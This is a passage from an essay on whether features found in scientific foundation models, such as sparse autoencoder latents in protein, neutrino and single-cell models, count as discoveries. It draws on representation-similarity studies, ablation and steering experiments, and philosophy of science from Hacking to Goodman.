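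The ranking test shows only that two models contain the same information. The energy errors are the evidence that this information is inadequate. The activations hadn't become simpler in every sense, since describing them took about ten independent variables for both OMol25 and OMat24. But a score of the models' agreement, based on the distances between all pairs of structures, was higher on these unfamiliar molecules than on the familiar materials, so anyone who used it as a sign of truth would have trusted the models more where they were less accurate.

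MACE-OFF, a potential trained on organic molecules, made accurate predictions for small molecules but agreed only weakly with the other good models. Edamadaka and colleagues suggest that it learned a solution that works only for a narrow range of molecules, and they note that an Orb potential does much better on a broader chemical test. But most of the other potentials were trained on materials, so MACE-OFF may differ from them simply because its training data did. Either way, accurate predictions for these molecules don't require the representation that most of the models share.

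Protein models may also agree because they all recognise protein families. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plato to Aristotle* that a protein's 25 nearest neighbours among 50,000 may be its close evolutionary relatives, which any model that recognises families would find, whatever else it had learned. They propose comparing each model with a simple measure of sequence similarity. The study also includes ESM3 and ProstT5 twice each, once reading sequences and once reading structures, although both models were trained on both kinds of data. Comparing ESM-2, which learned only from sequences, with ProteinMPNN, which learned from structures, is a cleaner test.

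### How much of one potential another contains

A neighbour score gives one number for a pair of models, so it can't show whether one model contains everything in the other and more. Chorna, Tisi and colleagues (2025) measured each direction separately in *Comparing the latent features of universal machine-learning interatomic potentials*. Using four potentials' activations for the same atoms, they fitted a linear map from each model's activations to each other model's and tested the maps on 1,000 atoms they had set aside.

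Their error is 0 for perfect reconstruction and about 1 for a map that does no better than predicting the average. One minus the square of the error gives the share of variation that the map recovers:

| Map from | To MACE | To PET-MAD | To DPA | To UMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACE | – | 64% | 19% | 63% |
| PET-MAD | 93% | – | 29% | 51% |
| DPA | 55% | 48% | – | 62% |
| UMA | 78% | 63% | 10% | – |

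On average, the maps recovered only about half of the variation. Fitting separate maps for small neighbourhoods of similar atoms reduced the average error from 0.66 to 0.37, so some of the difference arises because the relationships are curved rather than straight. Chorna and colleagues conclude that each model encodes chemistry in its own way. They don't find this surprising, since a model could in principle store the energy in one feature and fill the rest with unrelated information about the atoms.

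They then kept the MACE design and changed the training data. Across four datasets, the maps recovered about 90% of the variation on average. Two of these datasets differed only in the version of DFT used to compute them, yet models trained on them differed about as much as models trained on different collections. Training MACE twice on the same data with different seeds would show how much of this difference is ordinary variation between training runs.

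These results are somewhat at odds with the finding that data matter more than design. DPA and UMA were both set to reproduce OMat24 calculations, but a linear map from UMA's activations recovered only 10% of the variation in DPA's. However, the two studies used different measures, and a linear map has to reproduce everything in the target model's activations, including features that hardly affect its predictions. When UMA's dataset code was changed from OMat24 to OMol25, with the same atoms and the same network, a map from the new activations recovered only 4% of the variation in the original ones. A low figure therefore doesn't necessarily mean that two models have learned different chemistry.

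The direction of the mapping matters most for MACE-OFF. On organic structures, mapping from a MACE model trained on materials recovered practically all of MACE-OFF's variation, while the reverse mapping recovered 87% of the materials model's variation. So a feature of MACE-OFF might well be present in the materials model, even though MACE-OFF scored poorly on agreement with other models.

Models can also agree because they started from the same model. Researchers often fine-tune a published potential, which means training it further on a narrower set of data. Chorna and colleagues fine-tuned PET-MAD in four ways, and the resulting models recovered over 99% of one another's variation. If two laboratories fine-tune the same published model and find the same feature, the feature may come from that model.

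### What the similarity scores measure

Similarity scores can exaggerate agreement between models. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two reasons. Scores that use all the distances between items are above zero even for unrelated activations, and this chance level rises with the number of values per item. Researchers also often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two models with 12 layers each give 144 chances of a lucky match, and two with 48 layers each give 2,304. Larger models can therefore score higher without being more alike.

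Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the captions among the pictures and repeating the whole analysis. The correlation between agreement and language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for one widely used score based on all distances, but stayed near 0.85 for the neighbour score. They concluded that models converge on which items are neighbours, but not on the distances between them. Shi and colleagues reply that the correction for choosing the best layers can remove a real trend, so they regard convergence in overall distances as an open question.

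Shi and colleagues note that Edamadaka and colleagues didn't make this correction. It probably matters less for their OMat24 trend, which is based on neighbours, than for a similar trend on small molecules, which is based on all distances.

*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) argues that an image model and a language model can appear to agree because the collection used to compare them is small. Among only 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbour of a car may be any other car. Among millions, the nearest neighbour in an image model can be a car in the same pose, while in a language model it is a caption about the same make. When the collection grew from 1,024 items to 15 million, the neighbour score for one such pair of models fell from 0.135 to 0.008, while pairs of image models kept their agreement.

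Part of that fall comes from how the score is calculated, because the ten nearest neighbours among 15 million items are much closer than the ten nearest among 1,024. When Koepke and colleagues used the nearest 1% instead, agreement was stable. Image and language models therefore share broad categories but not fine detail, and a discovery is more likely to depend on the detail.

Interatomic potentials show a similar pattern. Li and Walsh (2025), in *Platonic representation of foundation machine learning interatomic potentials*, described each atom by its similarity to 100 reference atoms, which let them place seven potentials in a common space. The potentials arranged the chemical elements in much the same way, but a model with random weights did not.

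Yet no two of the seven shared more than 38% of their neighbours in that space. Li and Walsh also compared two crystal forms of titanium dioxide, which differ only in how their atoms are arranged. For each model, they subtracted one form's activations from the other's and compared the result with that from the largest MACE model. A similarity of 1 would mean the models represented the difference in the same way, but the six other models scored between 0.14 and 0.47. The models' representations were much more alike for broad chemistry than for the difference between two forms of one material.

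The choice of score can change whether two models appear to agree. Edamadaka and colleagues found strong agreement between some Orb potentials and MACE, whereas Li and Walsh found almost none between Orb and the MACE family. The first study averaged over all the atoms in a structure and the second compared single atoms, which could explain the conflict. Shi and colleagues suggest testing this by computing both scores on the same samples.

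### Similar representations and shared features

A discovery claim usually concerns one feature, but all of these scores describe whole representations. Suppose latent 7,302, the hypothetical unlabelled latent, fires in 30 proteins out of 50,000. A second protein model would otherwise have a neighbour score of 0.6 with the first, but it doesn't represent the pattern and gives those 30 proteins completely different neighbours. Their scores fall to zero, which lowers the average to 0.5996. The effect on other proteins' neighbour lists would be about as small, so nobody would notice from the score that the feature was missing.

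Two representations can also agree on neighbours while storing a property in different directions. Rotating a map doesn't change which towns are close together, but north may no longer be at the top. In *Shared Geometry Is Not Shared Physics*, Duraphe, Kannappan and colleagues (2026) found something like this in 36 models applied to galaxies observed with different telescopes. All 139 comparisons showed more agreement on neighbours than expected by chance.

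They then trained linear formulas to predict a galaxy's redshift, the stretching of its light as the universe expands, from models' activations for one telescope's images. On other images from the same survey, the formulas explained about half the variation in redshift on average. On another telescope's images of the same galaxies, every formula did worse than guessing the average redshift. New formulas fitted to each set of activations worked, so both sets contained information about redshift, but the direction that predicted it in one set didn't predict it in the other.

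Evidence about single features is harder to find. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) translates the activations of several language models into a common space and trains one sparse autoencoder (SAE) there. It reports that this shared SAE kept 94–99% of the benefit of SAEs trained separately for each model, as measured by the models' prediction error. That is encouraging, but it is again a result about the whole dictionary. The example latents were chosen because they agreed well across models, so they don't show how often a typical latent recurs.

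To test latent 7,302 directly, a researcher would start with the exact residues on which it fires. Using half of the proteins, she would search a second model for the latent that best matches those residues, then score the match on the other half. She would repeat the search in a copy of the second model with shuffled weights, as a baseline. If no latent matched, she could train a probe for the pattern, in case the second SAE had split it among several latents. If the probe worked in the real model but not in the shuffled copy, that would show that the second model had learned the pattern, but not that it stores the pattern as a single feature.

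### Which kinds of agreement rule out most

If the feature does recur, the value of the result depends on what differed between the two models. By Schupbach's criterion, a new test is useful if it can rule out an explanation that has survived so far. The usual forms of agreement, from weakest to strongest, are:

| What changes | Explanation it can rule out | Explanations that remain |
|---|---|---|
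| Seed of the SAE | An accident of the SAE's starting values | The SAE's sparsity penalty, the model and its data |
| Design of the model | A quirk of one network | Biases in the training data |
| Training dataset | A quirk of one collection | Errors common to both collections |
| Kind of measurement | An error peculiar to one way of observing | Bias in which objects researchers chose to study |

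Changing the dataset or the network design makes agreement between models more independent only if the new one really differs from the old. Two protein databases with different names may contain many of the same sequences, and two collections of DFT calculations may use the same approximation. A second dataset also does little to rule out a quirk of network design if both models have the same design, so it is best to change both the dataset and the design.

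Whether a new dataset or a new model design provides the more demanding test can depend on the inputs. On familiar materials, the models in Edamadaka and colleagues' study grouped by training dataset, so a new dataset is the more demanding test there, but on the unfamiliar molecules of OMol25 they grouped by design. If a feature fires mainly on structures unlike the training data, a model with a different design may therefore be the better check. This matters for discovery because researchers often hope to find something new in such structures.

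In astronomy, researchers can compare models across different kinds of measurement. A photograph records a galaxy's shape and colours, while a spectrum records how much light it emits at each wavelength, so the raw data have little in common. Borrell and colleagues found that the models whose activations for photographs agreed best with a spectrum model's also tended to predict galaxies' physical properties best. A fault in the camera couldn't easily explain this, because the spectra came from a different instrument. But the result concerns whole representations, and a claim about one feature would need the same kind of comparison for that feature.

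The researcher could look for latent 7,302's pattern in ProteinMPNN, which was trained on protein structures. Sequencing and structure determination produce different kinds of errors, so a match would be unlikely to come from errors in the sequence data. Shared ancestry could still explain it, because related proteins appear in both kinds of database. She would therefore need to test distant families separately.

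## What changing a feature shows, in the model and in the laboratory

Finding the same latent in several models, or in distant protein families, is still observation. Experimenters usually trust a claim more once they have changed something and got the effect they predicted. Researchers can easily change a latent by setting it to any value while the model runs. But this changes only the model, not the proteins, so it supports a claim about nature indirectly at best.

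### Hacking's positrons

In *Representing and Intervening*, Ian Hacking argues that we should believe in the things we can use. He describes a Stanford experiment that searched for free quarks, which would carry a fraction of an electron's charge. The physicists levitated a small niobium ball and changed its charge step by step to see whether it ever differed from a whole number of electron charges. They sprayed the ball with positrons, the positively charged counterparts of electrons, to raise its charge, and with electrons to lower it. Hacking concluded that "if you can spray them then they are real".

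While electrons only help to explain some data, a sceptic can look for another explanation. Hacking thinks there is no longer good reason to doubt that electrons exist once physicists build devices that rely on their properties to investigate something else. His argument supports belief in the tool but not in the thing under investigation. The Stanford group used positrons in its search for fractional charges and reported finding them. Other laboratories didn't confirm the finding, but nobody stopped believing in positrons as a result.

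David Resnik objected in 1994 that the physicists knew they were spraying positrons only because they accepted much of the theory about radioactive sources and charge. On this view, Hacking infers the existence of positrons as the best explanation of the effect, which is the kind of argument he hoped to avoid. Dudley Shapere pointed out that astronomers use gravitational lenses, massive objects that bend light, to study more distant galaxies, although nobody can control a gravitational lens. So we may not need to be able to manipulate something to believe in it.

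Axel Gelfert's 2003 objection matters most for latents. He argued that successful manipulation shows that something responds reliably, but not what that something is. When an electron leaves its place in a silicon crystal, a neighbouring electron can fill the gap, leaving a new gap next door. The gap moves through the crystal as if it were a positive particle, and engineers call it a hole. Transistors depend on injecting holes and steering them with voltages, yet a hole is only a pattern in the behaviour of many electrons. Likewise, a latent may let a researcher steer a model reliably even if its label is wrong.

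### Changing the model, the input or the protein

In *Causal circuit tracing reveals distinct computational architectures in single-cell foundation models*, Kendiukhov (2026) separates two meanings of "causal". Model-internal causality is what researchers establish by intervening on a model. Biological causality is what happens in cells. A third kind of intervention, editing the model's input, is easy to mistake for a biological experiment because it looks like a mutation. For latent 4,117, the hypothetical zinc detector, the three would be:

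| What the researcher changes | Example | What the result is about |
|---|---|---|
| The latent | Set latent 4,117 to zero | Whether ESM-2's predictions depend on it |
| The input | Replace the H for histidine with another letter | What the latent responds to |
| The protein | Replace the histidine in a real protein | Whether the protein needs it to bind zinc |

Any of these can succeed where another fails. If latent 4,117 really tracks one group of bacteria, setting it to zero could still damage ESM-2's predictions, because a protein's ancestry helps to predict its amino acids. Conversely, if ESM-2 has another way to predict the histidine, setting the latent to zero might have no effect even though the histidine is essential for binding zinc.

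### Bright and clean events in the Antarctic ice

*Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues, 2026) shows how much work it takes to establish causality even within a model. The paper examines PolarBERT, a model of data from the IceCube telescope, which consists of thousands of light sensors on long cables in the Antarctic ice. When a neutrino hits the ice, it can produce charged particles that give off light, which the sensors record as pulses.

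PolarBERT condenses the pulses from each event into a summary of 256 numbers. A small additional network uses only this summary to predict the direction the neutrino came from. The events were simulated, so the researchers knew every true direction. The predictions were off by 59° on average, compared with 90° for guessing.

The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with 1,024 latents on the summaries. They split a million events into five sets, using 75% to train the SAE, 10% to check its reconstructions, 7% to look for interesting latents, 6% to retest those latents and 2% for interventions. They retested on separate events because a latent could have scored well by chance on the events used to select it.

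IceCube marks a pulse as auxiliary if no neighbouring sensor on the same cable recorded light at nearly the same time, which makes the pulse more likely to be noise. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues called an event clean if auxiliary pulses made up less than 5% of both its pulses and its total charge, a measure of the light recorded. One latent fired mostly on clean events with a high total charge, so they named it "bright-clean". On the retest set, it separated these events from those dominated by auxiliary pulses with an AUROC of 0.91.

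That score might have reflected only brightness, since clean events also tend to be bright. The researchers therefore compared events that were alike in five other variables: the number of pulses, the total charge, the number of non-auxiliary pulses, and the two angles of the true direction. The AUROC fell to 0.79, so the matched variables accounted for only part of the original score.

Matching eliminated some impressive candidates. Clean events were 15 times as common among one latent's strongest activations as in the data overall, but its AUROC after matching was 0.51, about the same as guessing. Matching isn't always possible. For a latent that responded to auxiliary pulses, the researchers couldn't match on the number of non-auxiliary pulses, because clean and auxiliary events hardly overlap in that number.

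### Testing whether the direction head uses the latent

The researchers then set the bright-clean latent to zero and passed the altered summary to the direction head. The head's error rose by 0.034°. Ablating unrelated latents that fire about equally often raised it by a similar amount, 0.024°. The bright-clean latent therefore did not meet the standard the researchers had set in advance, which required a causal latent to raise the error by at least 0.05° and by clearly more than twenty such controls did.

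The head does depend on the summary as a whole. Replacing the summary with the average one moved the predicted direction by 56°. That figure measures how far the prediction moved, while 0.034° is a change in the average error, so the two aren't directly comparable. A latent could shift every prediction by several degrees and leave the average error unchanged, if half of the predictions got better and half got worse. But Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues report that the predicted directions themselves hardly changed.

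Several further tests closed off ways in which the ablation might have missed something:

- A head might not need a latent but still respond to it. The researchers wrote values typical of clean events into auxiliary ones, and the reverse, without changing the predicted direction.
- The information might be spread over many latents. They removed all 194 latents whose average activation fell steadily as auxiliary pulses increased, and the error changed by 0.02°.
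- The SAE might have lost what the head needs. Its reconstructions moved the predicted direction by only 0.65° on average.
- The result might depend on the SAE's seed. They trained four SAEs and found a similar latent in each. It passed all the matching tests in three of them, and removing it never had a meaningful effect.

The repetition was useful because, in one of the four SAEs, the large group of latents did affect the direction by about 10°. That group happened to include a latent that the whole reconstruction depended on. Someone who had trained only that SAE might have concluded that the direction head relies on how clean an event is.

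### When a large effect has no simple meaning

Setting one latent in the main SAE to zero raised the direction error by 15° on bright, clean events. The latent's average value rose with an event's total charge, so "brightness" would have been a natural label, and the increase in error looks like evidence that the head uses brightness.

Two other results count against that reading. The latent barely distinguished the brightest fifth of events from the dimmest fifth (AUROC 0.53), and raising its value also increased the error. The head worked best when the latent kept its normal value for that event, and a change in either direction produced a summary unlike those the head had been trained on. In the same way, raising or lowering a radio's supply voltage can ruin the sound, although the voltage doesn't carry the music. When an ablation has a large effect, researchers therefore also need to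 vary the latent by degrees and check whether the output changes as the label implies.

Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues also looked for what the direction head does use, without starting from a label. For each of 8,000 events, they calculated how much a small nudge to the summary along each of its 256 dimensions would change the predicted direction, then combined the results. One axis accounted for 98% of the total sensitivity on the retest set. It was only 5.6° from the axis they had found on a separate set of events, whereas two random directions would be about 90° apart. Nudging summaries along such sensitive directions changed the predictions, but the axis did not match any of the validated latents or the directions that best predict charge or the share of auxiliary pulses.

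The axis is stable and has real effects, but most predictions don't depend on it. For a typical event, it captures none of the head's sensitivity. The total sensitivity is a sum of squares, so a few very sensitive events can dominate it. If one event in a hundred has a sensitivity of 10 and the rest have 0.1, the one contributes 100 to the total and the other 99 together contribute 0.99.

### A second head that uses the latent

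The bright-clean latent might have been useless to any head, so the researchers trained a second head on the same summaries to predict the size of the direction head's error. This time, setting the latent to zero raised an event's predicted error far more than the controls did, for example from 10° to about 14°, and the effect appeared with all four SAEs. Removing the group of 194 latents more than doubled the predicted errors. The increase made sense, because an event that looks less clean should be harder to reconstruct.

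Whether a feature is causally relevant depends on the task. The same latent, in the same summary, was irrelevant to one head and important to the other. A head may never use a feature that has a clear physical meaning, so if ablating a feature has no effect, that is no reason to deny that it tracks something in the world. If ablation does have an effect, the head depends on the feature, but this is no reason to believe that the feature's label is right, because a head can also depend on a direction that nobody can name.

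The second head was also useful. Keeping the 20% of events with the lowest predicted errors reduced the median error from 51° to 3.2°, while keeping the brightest 20% reduced it only to 20°. A linear formula fitted to the same summaries did just as well, so the SAE helped explain the head but did not account for its accuracy.

Physicists already expected bright, clean events to be easier to reconstruct, so Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues treat the second head as a check that their method can find a causal feature when there is one. They also searched for unexpected latents and found 207 whose average activation rose or fell steadily with the neutrino's angle to the vertical, but none passed the matching test. Even if one had passed, the result would have been established only for simulated neutrinos until someone found the same pattern in real ones.

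### Steering towards zinc fingers

Protein researchers use similar interventions to design sequences. Villegas Garcia and Ansuini (2025), in *Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models through Sparse Autoencoders*, identified latents in the small ESM-2 that fire on zinc fingers. They started from random sequences, raised the two best latents, let the model choose new amino acids, and repeated this a hundred times. An online tool for recognising zinc fingers found 24 matches in 180 sequences. Raising only the best latent produced three matches, and raising random latents or none produced no matches.

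The random latents are a valuable control because they show that not just any disturbance to the model produces the result. The experiment is good evidence that these latents push ESM-2 towards sequences resembling known zinc fingers, though the matches were on average only 31% similar to the known sequences. But nobody made the proteins, so we don't know whether any of them binds zinc.

In *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders*, Parsan, Yang and Yang (2025) studied the 3-billion-parameter version of ESM-2, which supplies activations to the structure predictor ESMFold. They found a latent linked to how strongly residues repel water, and turned it down while ESMFold was predicting the structure of myoglobin, a protein that stores oxygen in muscle. The surface exposed to water grew by 31.5% in the predicted structure, even when ESMFold still received myoglobin's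 correct sequence.

The intervention changed ESM-2's activations but left the sequence and surface of real myoglobin the same, so the steered structure is a prediction about a protein that doesn't exist. The result shows that ESMFold takes information about water from ESM-2's activations, but it can't show how water affects the folding of myoglobin. Parsan and colleagues describe the experiment as a case study and note that a simpler method, such as an ordinary probe, might have had the same effect.

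*Dissecting and Steering Cell Identity in a Single-Cell Foundation Model* describes combinations of latents that shift the model's representation of one type of immune cell, the CD4+ T cell, towards the profile of another, the CD8+ T cell. This result does not show whether the corresponding genes would convert a living cell.

### When another model is the judge

A protein's sequence doesn't show whether it works, so researchers often use a second model to predict this. In *Sparse Autoencoders in Protein Engineering Campaigns*, researchers steered ZymCTRL, a model that writes enzyme sequences, towards more active versions of an enzyme that breaks down starch. They judged the results with a predictor trained on measured activities. Of 45 interventions, 11 changed the predicted activity significantly, and only four of those raised its median. All four fixed a latent at the highest value seen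 in training. The median predicted activity with this method was 1.14, compared with 1.05 without steering. The researchers left laboratory tests to future work.

Part of any predicted gain is likely to be error. Suppose the true improvements among designs and the predictor's errors both average zero and have the same variance. A design with a predicted gain of 2 units will then have a true gain of 1 on average, because half of the variation in the predictions is error. If steering leads to sequences unlike any the predictor was trained on, the predictor's errors will probably be larger. If their variance is four times as large, the expected true gain falls to 2/(1 + 4), or 0.4.

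The risk is greater when the predictor used to assess results also guides the search. The same study trained ZymCTRL further, partly to produce sequences with high predicted activity, and then used predicted activity to assess the mutations this training favoured. A mutation that scored well only because of a flaw in the predictor would have looked like a success at both stages.

Laboratory data can sometimes replace the predictor. Tsui, Talreja and Aghazadeh (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Low-N Protein Function Prediction and Design*, used only 24 measured sequences per experiment to decide which latents to raise, then designed 50 variants. For five of their six datasets, a trained network scored the designs. For the sixth, another group had already measured how well a small antibody-binding protein works with practically every combination of amino acids at four positions, so Tsui and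 colleagues could look up the true values:

| Method of design | Average measured fitness | Best variant |
|---|---|---|
| Steering SAE latents | 0.67 | 3.89 |
| Random mutations | 0.33 | 3.61 |
| Search guided by ESM-2's output scores | 0.15 | 1.69 |
| Search guided by ESM-2's activations | 0.08 | 1.69 |

The natural protein scores 1 on this scale, so the average steered variant was worse than the original, though the best was nearly four times as good. Steering looks far better than the two other ESM-2 methods, but random mutation is a more demanding comparison, and it found a variant almost as good as steering's best. Steering's average was 0.34 higher than random mutation's, about twice the standard error of the difference, which is suggestive but not strong evidence. Some of the difference could also arise if steering changed fewer positions, since variants closer to the natural protein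 usually work better.

### Ablations compared with real gene knockdowns

Biologists have used a technique called CRISPR interference to reduce the activity of thousands of genes in living cells, one gene at a time. Many of these genes code for transcription factors, proteins that bind DNA and turn other genes up or down. Researchers can use the published results to compare interventions on a single-cell model with interventions on cells.

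*Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* ablated 50 latents in Geneformer, each labeled with a set of genes. A typical ablation changed the model's predictions for those genes 2.4 times as much as its predictions for other genes. In scGPT the ratio was 0.98, so ablation affected the labeled genes no more than the others, but that test gave every gene the same artificial activity level and may have missed an effect.

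The study then gave Geneformer measurements from cells in which biologists had reduced a gene's activity. At least one latent changed for 92 of 100 genes. But if the latents represented regulation, reducing a transcription factor should mainly have changed the latents for the genes that the factor controls. That happened for only three of 48 factors. With a second SAE, trained on cells from more tissues, it happened for five, none of which were among the original three.

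The paper concludes that Geneformer has learned which genes are active together but little about which genes control others. That is plausible, and the lack of overlap suggests that even the few successes were partly luck. But the test used only 20 cells for each gene and an incomplete list of the factors' targets. It would help to check whether the targets' measured activity had changed in those cells, because Geneformer couldn't have detected a change that was absent from its input.

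Kendiukhov, who also wrote that study, later compared the two kinds of intervention gene by gene. He set a latent in an early layer to zero and recorded the effect on latents in later layers. The effects were highly reproducible. Their sizes in 50 cells correlated at 0.97 with those in 200 cells, and no effect changed sign. He then translated each latent into the genes that activate it most strongly, which gave predictions of the form "reducing gene A lowers gene B". In one cell line, 52.08% of about 785,000 such predictions had the right direction. In another, 56.40% did.

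The second figure looks better than a coin toss, but the right comparison isn't 50%. About 85% of the predictions were for a decrease, and so were somewhat more than half of the measurements. If 55% of the measurements were decreases, unrelated predictions would agree with them in

0.85 × 0.55 + 0.15 × 0.45 = 53.5%

of cases. After Kendiukhov made this correction with the actual proportions, the predictions beat chance by 0.03 percentage points in the first line and 0.35 in the second. So an effect can be almost perfectly repeatable inside a model and have practically no connection with what happens in cells.

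Kendiukhov found somewhat larger advantages, of 0.89 and 1.03 points, for pairs in which other experiments had shown that the first gene's protein binds near the second gene. He takes this as a weak sign that the model has learned direct regulation. But there were only about 3,500 and 5,000 such pairs. Even if all the pairs were independent, the standard errors would be about 0.8 and 0.7 points, so neither advantage is clearly different from zero.

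### BPNet and the edited genome

The best example of testing a network's pattern in the laboratory predates the use of SAEs in biology. In 2021 Žiga Avsec and colleagues published BPNet, a network that takes 1,000 letters of DNA and predicts, letter by letter, how strongly each of four transcription factors binds there in mouse embryonic stem cells. They calculated how much each letter contributed to a prediction and grouped the recurring high-scoring stretches into motifs.

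To learn how the motifs affect one another, researchers placed pairs of them at different distances in artificial sequences and recorded BPNet's predictions. The model predicted that the factor Nanog would bind best when its motif was a multiple of about 10.5 letters from another motif. Since 10.5 letters is roughly one turn of the DNA helix, the two motifs would lie on the same side of the molecule. The model also predicted that a motif for the factor Sox2 would strengthen nearby Nanog binding much more than a Nanog motif would strengthen Sox2 binding.

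So far, these rules describe how BPNet responds to edited inputs. Avsec and colleagues then edited the genome of living stem cells, disabling a Sox2 motif in some cells and a neighbouring Nanog motif in others. Disabling the Sox2 motif reduced binding by both Sox2 and Nanog, while disabling the Nanog motif reduced Nanog binding but left Sox2 largely unaffected. BPNet had predicted this asymmetry, and the evidence for it no longer depends on how the network works.

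The edits tested the second rule but not the first. They disabled motifs without moving them, so the preference for multiples of 10.5 letters still rests on the network and the binding data. Testing that preference by editing would mean inserting letters between two motifs. Five extra letters should weaken Nanog's binding by turning the motifs to opposite sides of the helix, and ten should largely restore it, which an effect of distance alone would not do.

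BPNet predicts a quantity that a laboratory can measure, so each rule found in it came with a definite prediction about what an edit would do. Protein language models lack this advantage. ESM-2 predicts hidden amino acids, so researchers must decide what a latent means before they can use it to predict the result of an experiment.

### What laboratories have tested so far

As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published an experiment like Avsec's for an SAE latent. The steered proteins described above exist only as sequences and predicted structures, and Goodfire's Alzheimer's biomarker was tested on existing blood samples, without any intervention. The closest substitutes compare latents with the results of mutation experiments that laboratories had already done for other reasons.

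*MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* describes one of the more careful comparisons. The researchers used measurements of how mutations affect the stability of protein domains, the parts of proteins that fold independently. On some of the domains, they selected 1,404 of their SAE's 40,960 latents to make the model's predictions match the measurements as closely as possible, and discarded the rest. On domains with less than 30% sequence similarity to the ones used for selection, the median correlation with measured stability was 0.61. The median for the unaltered ESM-2 was 0.43 across all the domains.

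This is good evidence about the selected latents as a group, but not about any one of them. The researchers also used the latents to design more stable domains, but evaluated those designs only by computer.

*Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* reports that, in five experiments on kinases (enzymes that attach phosphate groups to other proteins), the silencing of labelled latents was concentrated in a region called subdomain IX. Biologists already knew that damage to this region severely impairs kinases, so the result supports the method but doesn't add to what they know.

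Even if a steered protein succeeded in the laboratory, that would be weak evidence about the latent used to design it. Raising a latent changes many amino acids at once, and the protein might improve for reasons unrelated to the latent's label. For example, the new sequence might be closer to that of a more stable relative. Testing the latent itself requires controls like those in the neutrino study.

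For latent 7,302, the hypothetical unlabelled latent, researchers could choose 40 single mutations spread over its thirty proteins. Half would silence the latent, and half would leave it active. The two halves should match in how evolutionarily conserved the mutated positions are and how much damage ESM-2 predicts. The researchers would record their prediction, then make the proteins and test whether each one still works. They would measure folding separately, because a mutation that unfolds a protein destroys almost any function.

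Suppose 14 of the 20 silencing mutations destroyed a protein's function without stopping it from folding, compared with 5 of the 20 other mutations. A difference this large would arise by chance about once in a hundred tries. It would show that the latent marks positions the proteins need for something other than folding, and that conservation doesn't explain the result.

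## Patterns, laws and mechanisms

If the experiment on latent 7,302 comes out as imagined, the researcher has learned something about proteins, but she still has to decide whether to call it a regularity, a law or part of a mechanism. Each description commits her to different predictions. Philosophers of science worked out these distinctions using older examples. Recent studies of planetary orbits, protein folding and drug binding show how easy it is to confuse them when a model is accurate.

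### Data, phenomena and patterns

James Bogen and James Woodward argued in 1988 that scientific theories explain phenomena, not data. Data are the records from a particular experiment, such as a column of thermometer readings taken while lead melts. The readings vary because of the thermometer, impurities in the lead and the person reading the scale. The phenomenon is that lead melts at about 327°C, even if no reading was exactly 327. A theory of metals should explain the melting point, but it doesn't have to explain why one reading was half a degree high.

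A latent's activations are data in this sense. "Latent 7,302 fired in thirty proteins" records a result from one sparse autoencoder (SAE) applied to one model, whereas "these proteins stop working when this position changes" describes a phenomenon. People can discover a phenomenon without explaining it, as they did with the melting point of lead long before anyone had a theory of metals.

James McAllister objected in 1997 that any set of data fits endlessly many patterns, each with its own leftover error, so researchers have to choose which one to call the phenomenon. In *Real Patterns* (1991), Daniel Dennett had offered a way to narrow that choice. He counted a pattern as real if it allows a description of the data that is shorter than listing them item by item.

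A row of 1,000 squares that alternate between black and white, with some exceptions, can be described by listing every square, which takes 1,000 bits (yes-or-no answers). If ten squares break the rule, a short statement of the rule plus about 78 bits to locate the exceptions is enough. Locating 250 exceptions takes about 806 bits. Locating 500 takes about 995, and stating the rule uses up the 5 or so bits saved.

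Training a protein language model rewards something similar, because the usual loss measures how many bits it takes to identify a hidden residue given the visible ones. A latent that lowers the loss therefore probably reflects a real pattern in the sequences. But Dennett's criterion is easy to meet. A model can also save bits by detecting an over-sampled group of bacteria, and the predictive but meaningless features that Buckner discusses would pass too. The criterion rules out noise, but not patterns that come from how people collected the data.

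### Laws and mechanisms

A law, unlike a pattern, also covers conditions that nobody has tried. Woodward proposed grading a generalisation by how much someone can change the conditions before it fails. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but pushing the needle down doesn't cause one. A spring's stretch stays proportional to its load when someone changes the load, until the spring permanently deforms.

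Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver gave the standard account of mechanisms in 2000. A mechanism consists of entities and activities organised so that they regularly lead from starting conditions to an end result. One of their examples is how nerve cells communicate. An electrical pulse reaches the end of a cell and opens channels in its membrane. Calcium flows in, and small sacs release a chemical that binds to receptors on the next cell. The fact that a pulse in one cell precedes a response in the next is only a pattern. Someone who also knew the mechanism could predict that removing calcium from the surrounding fluid would block the response, even though the pulse still arrived.

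In a common type of zinc finger, two cysteines and two histidines bind the zinc ion. This mechanism implies that the finger should unfold without zinc, and that another metal that binds the same residues, such as cobalt, might replace zinc. Neither prediction follows from the pattern alone, which is that the four residues recur at characteristic distances along the chain.

A law can be useful without a mechanism. Newton's law of gravitation let astronomers calculate the paths of comets that nobody had studied, although Newton declined to say what causes gravity. Requiring a mechanism for every discovery would therefore be too strict.

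### Grue

Fitting all the data isn't enough even to justify a category. Nelson Goodman showed this in 1955 with an invented colour. A thing is "grue" if it is green and examined before 2030, or blue and not examined before 2030. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The hypothesis that all emeralds are grue therefore fits all the evidence, yet it implies that emeralds first examined in 2031 will be blue.

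Goodman argued that we can't dismiss "grue" just because its definition mentions a date, since which definitions need a date depends on which words we start with. Let "bleen" mean blue if examined before 2030 and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need a date to define "green", as grue if examined before 2030 and bleen otherwise.

SAEs can produce categories like this. The absorbed latent described earlier fires on every metal-binding residue except those in zinc fingers, so it matches "metal-binding" perfectly on a test set without zinc fingers.

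Goodman's own solution was to prefer words with a history of successful predictions. This is a problem for discovery because a new category has no history, although he let new words borrow some standing from related ones. W. V. Quine argued in 1969 that green things form a natural kind and grue things don't. Natural selection gave us a rough sense of which things are alike, and science has since improved on it, for example by classing whales with mammals instead of fish. Richard Boyd added that some underlying process keeps a kind's properties together, so finding a few of them is a reason to expect the rest.

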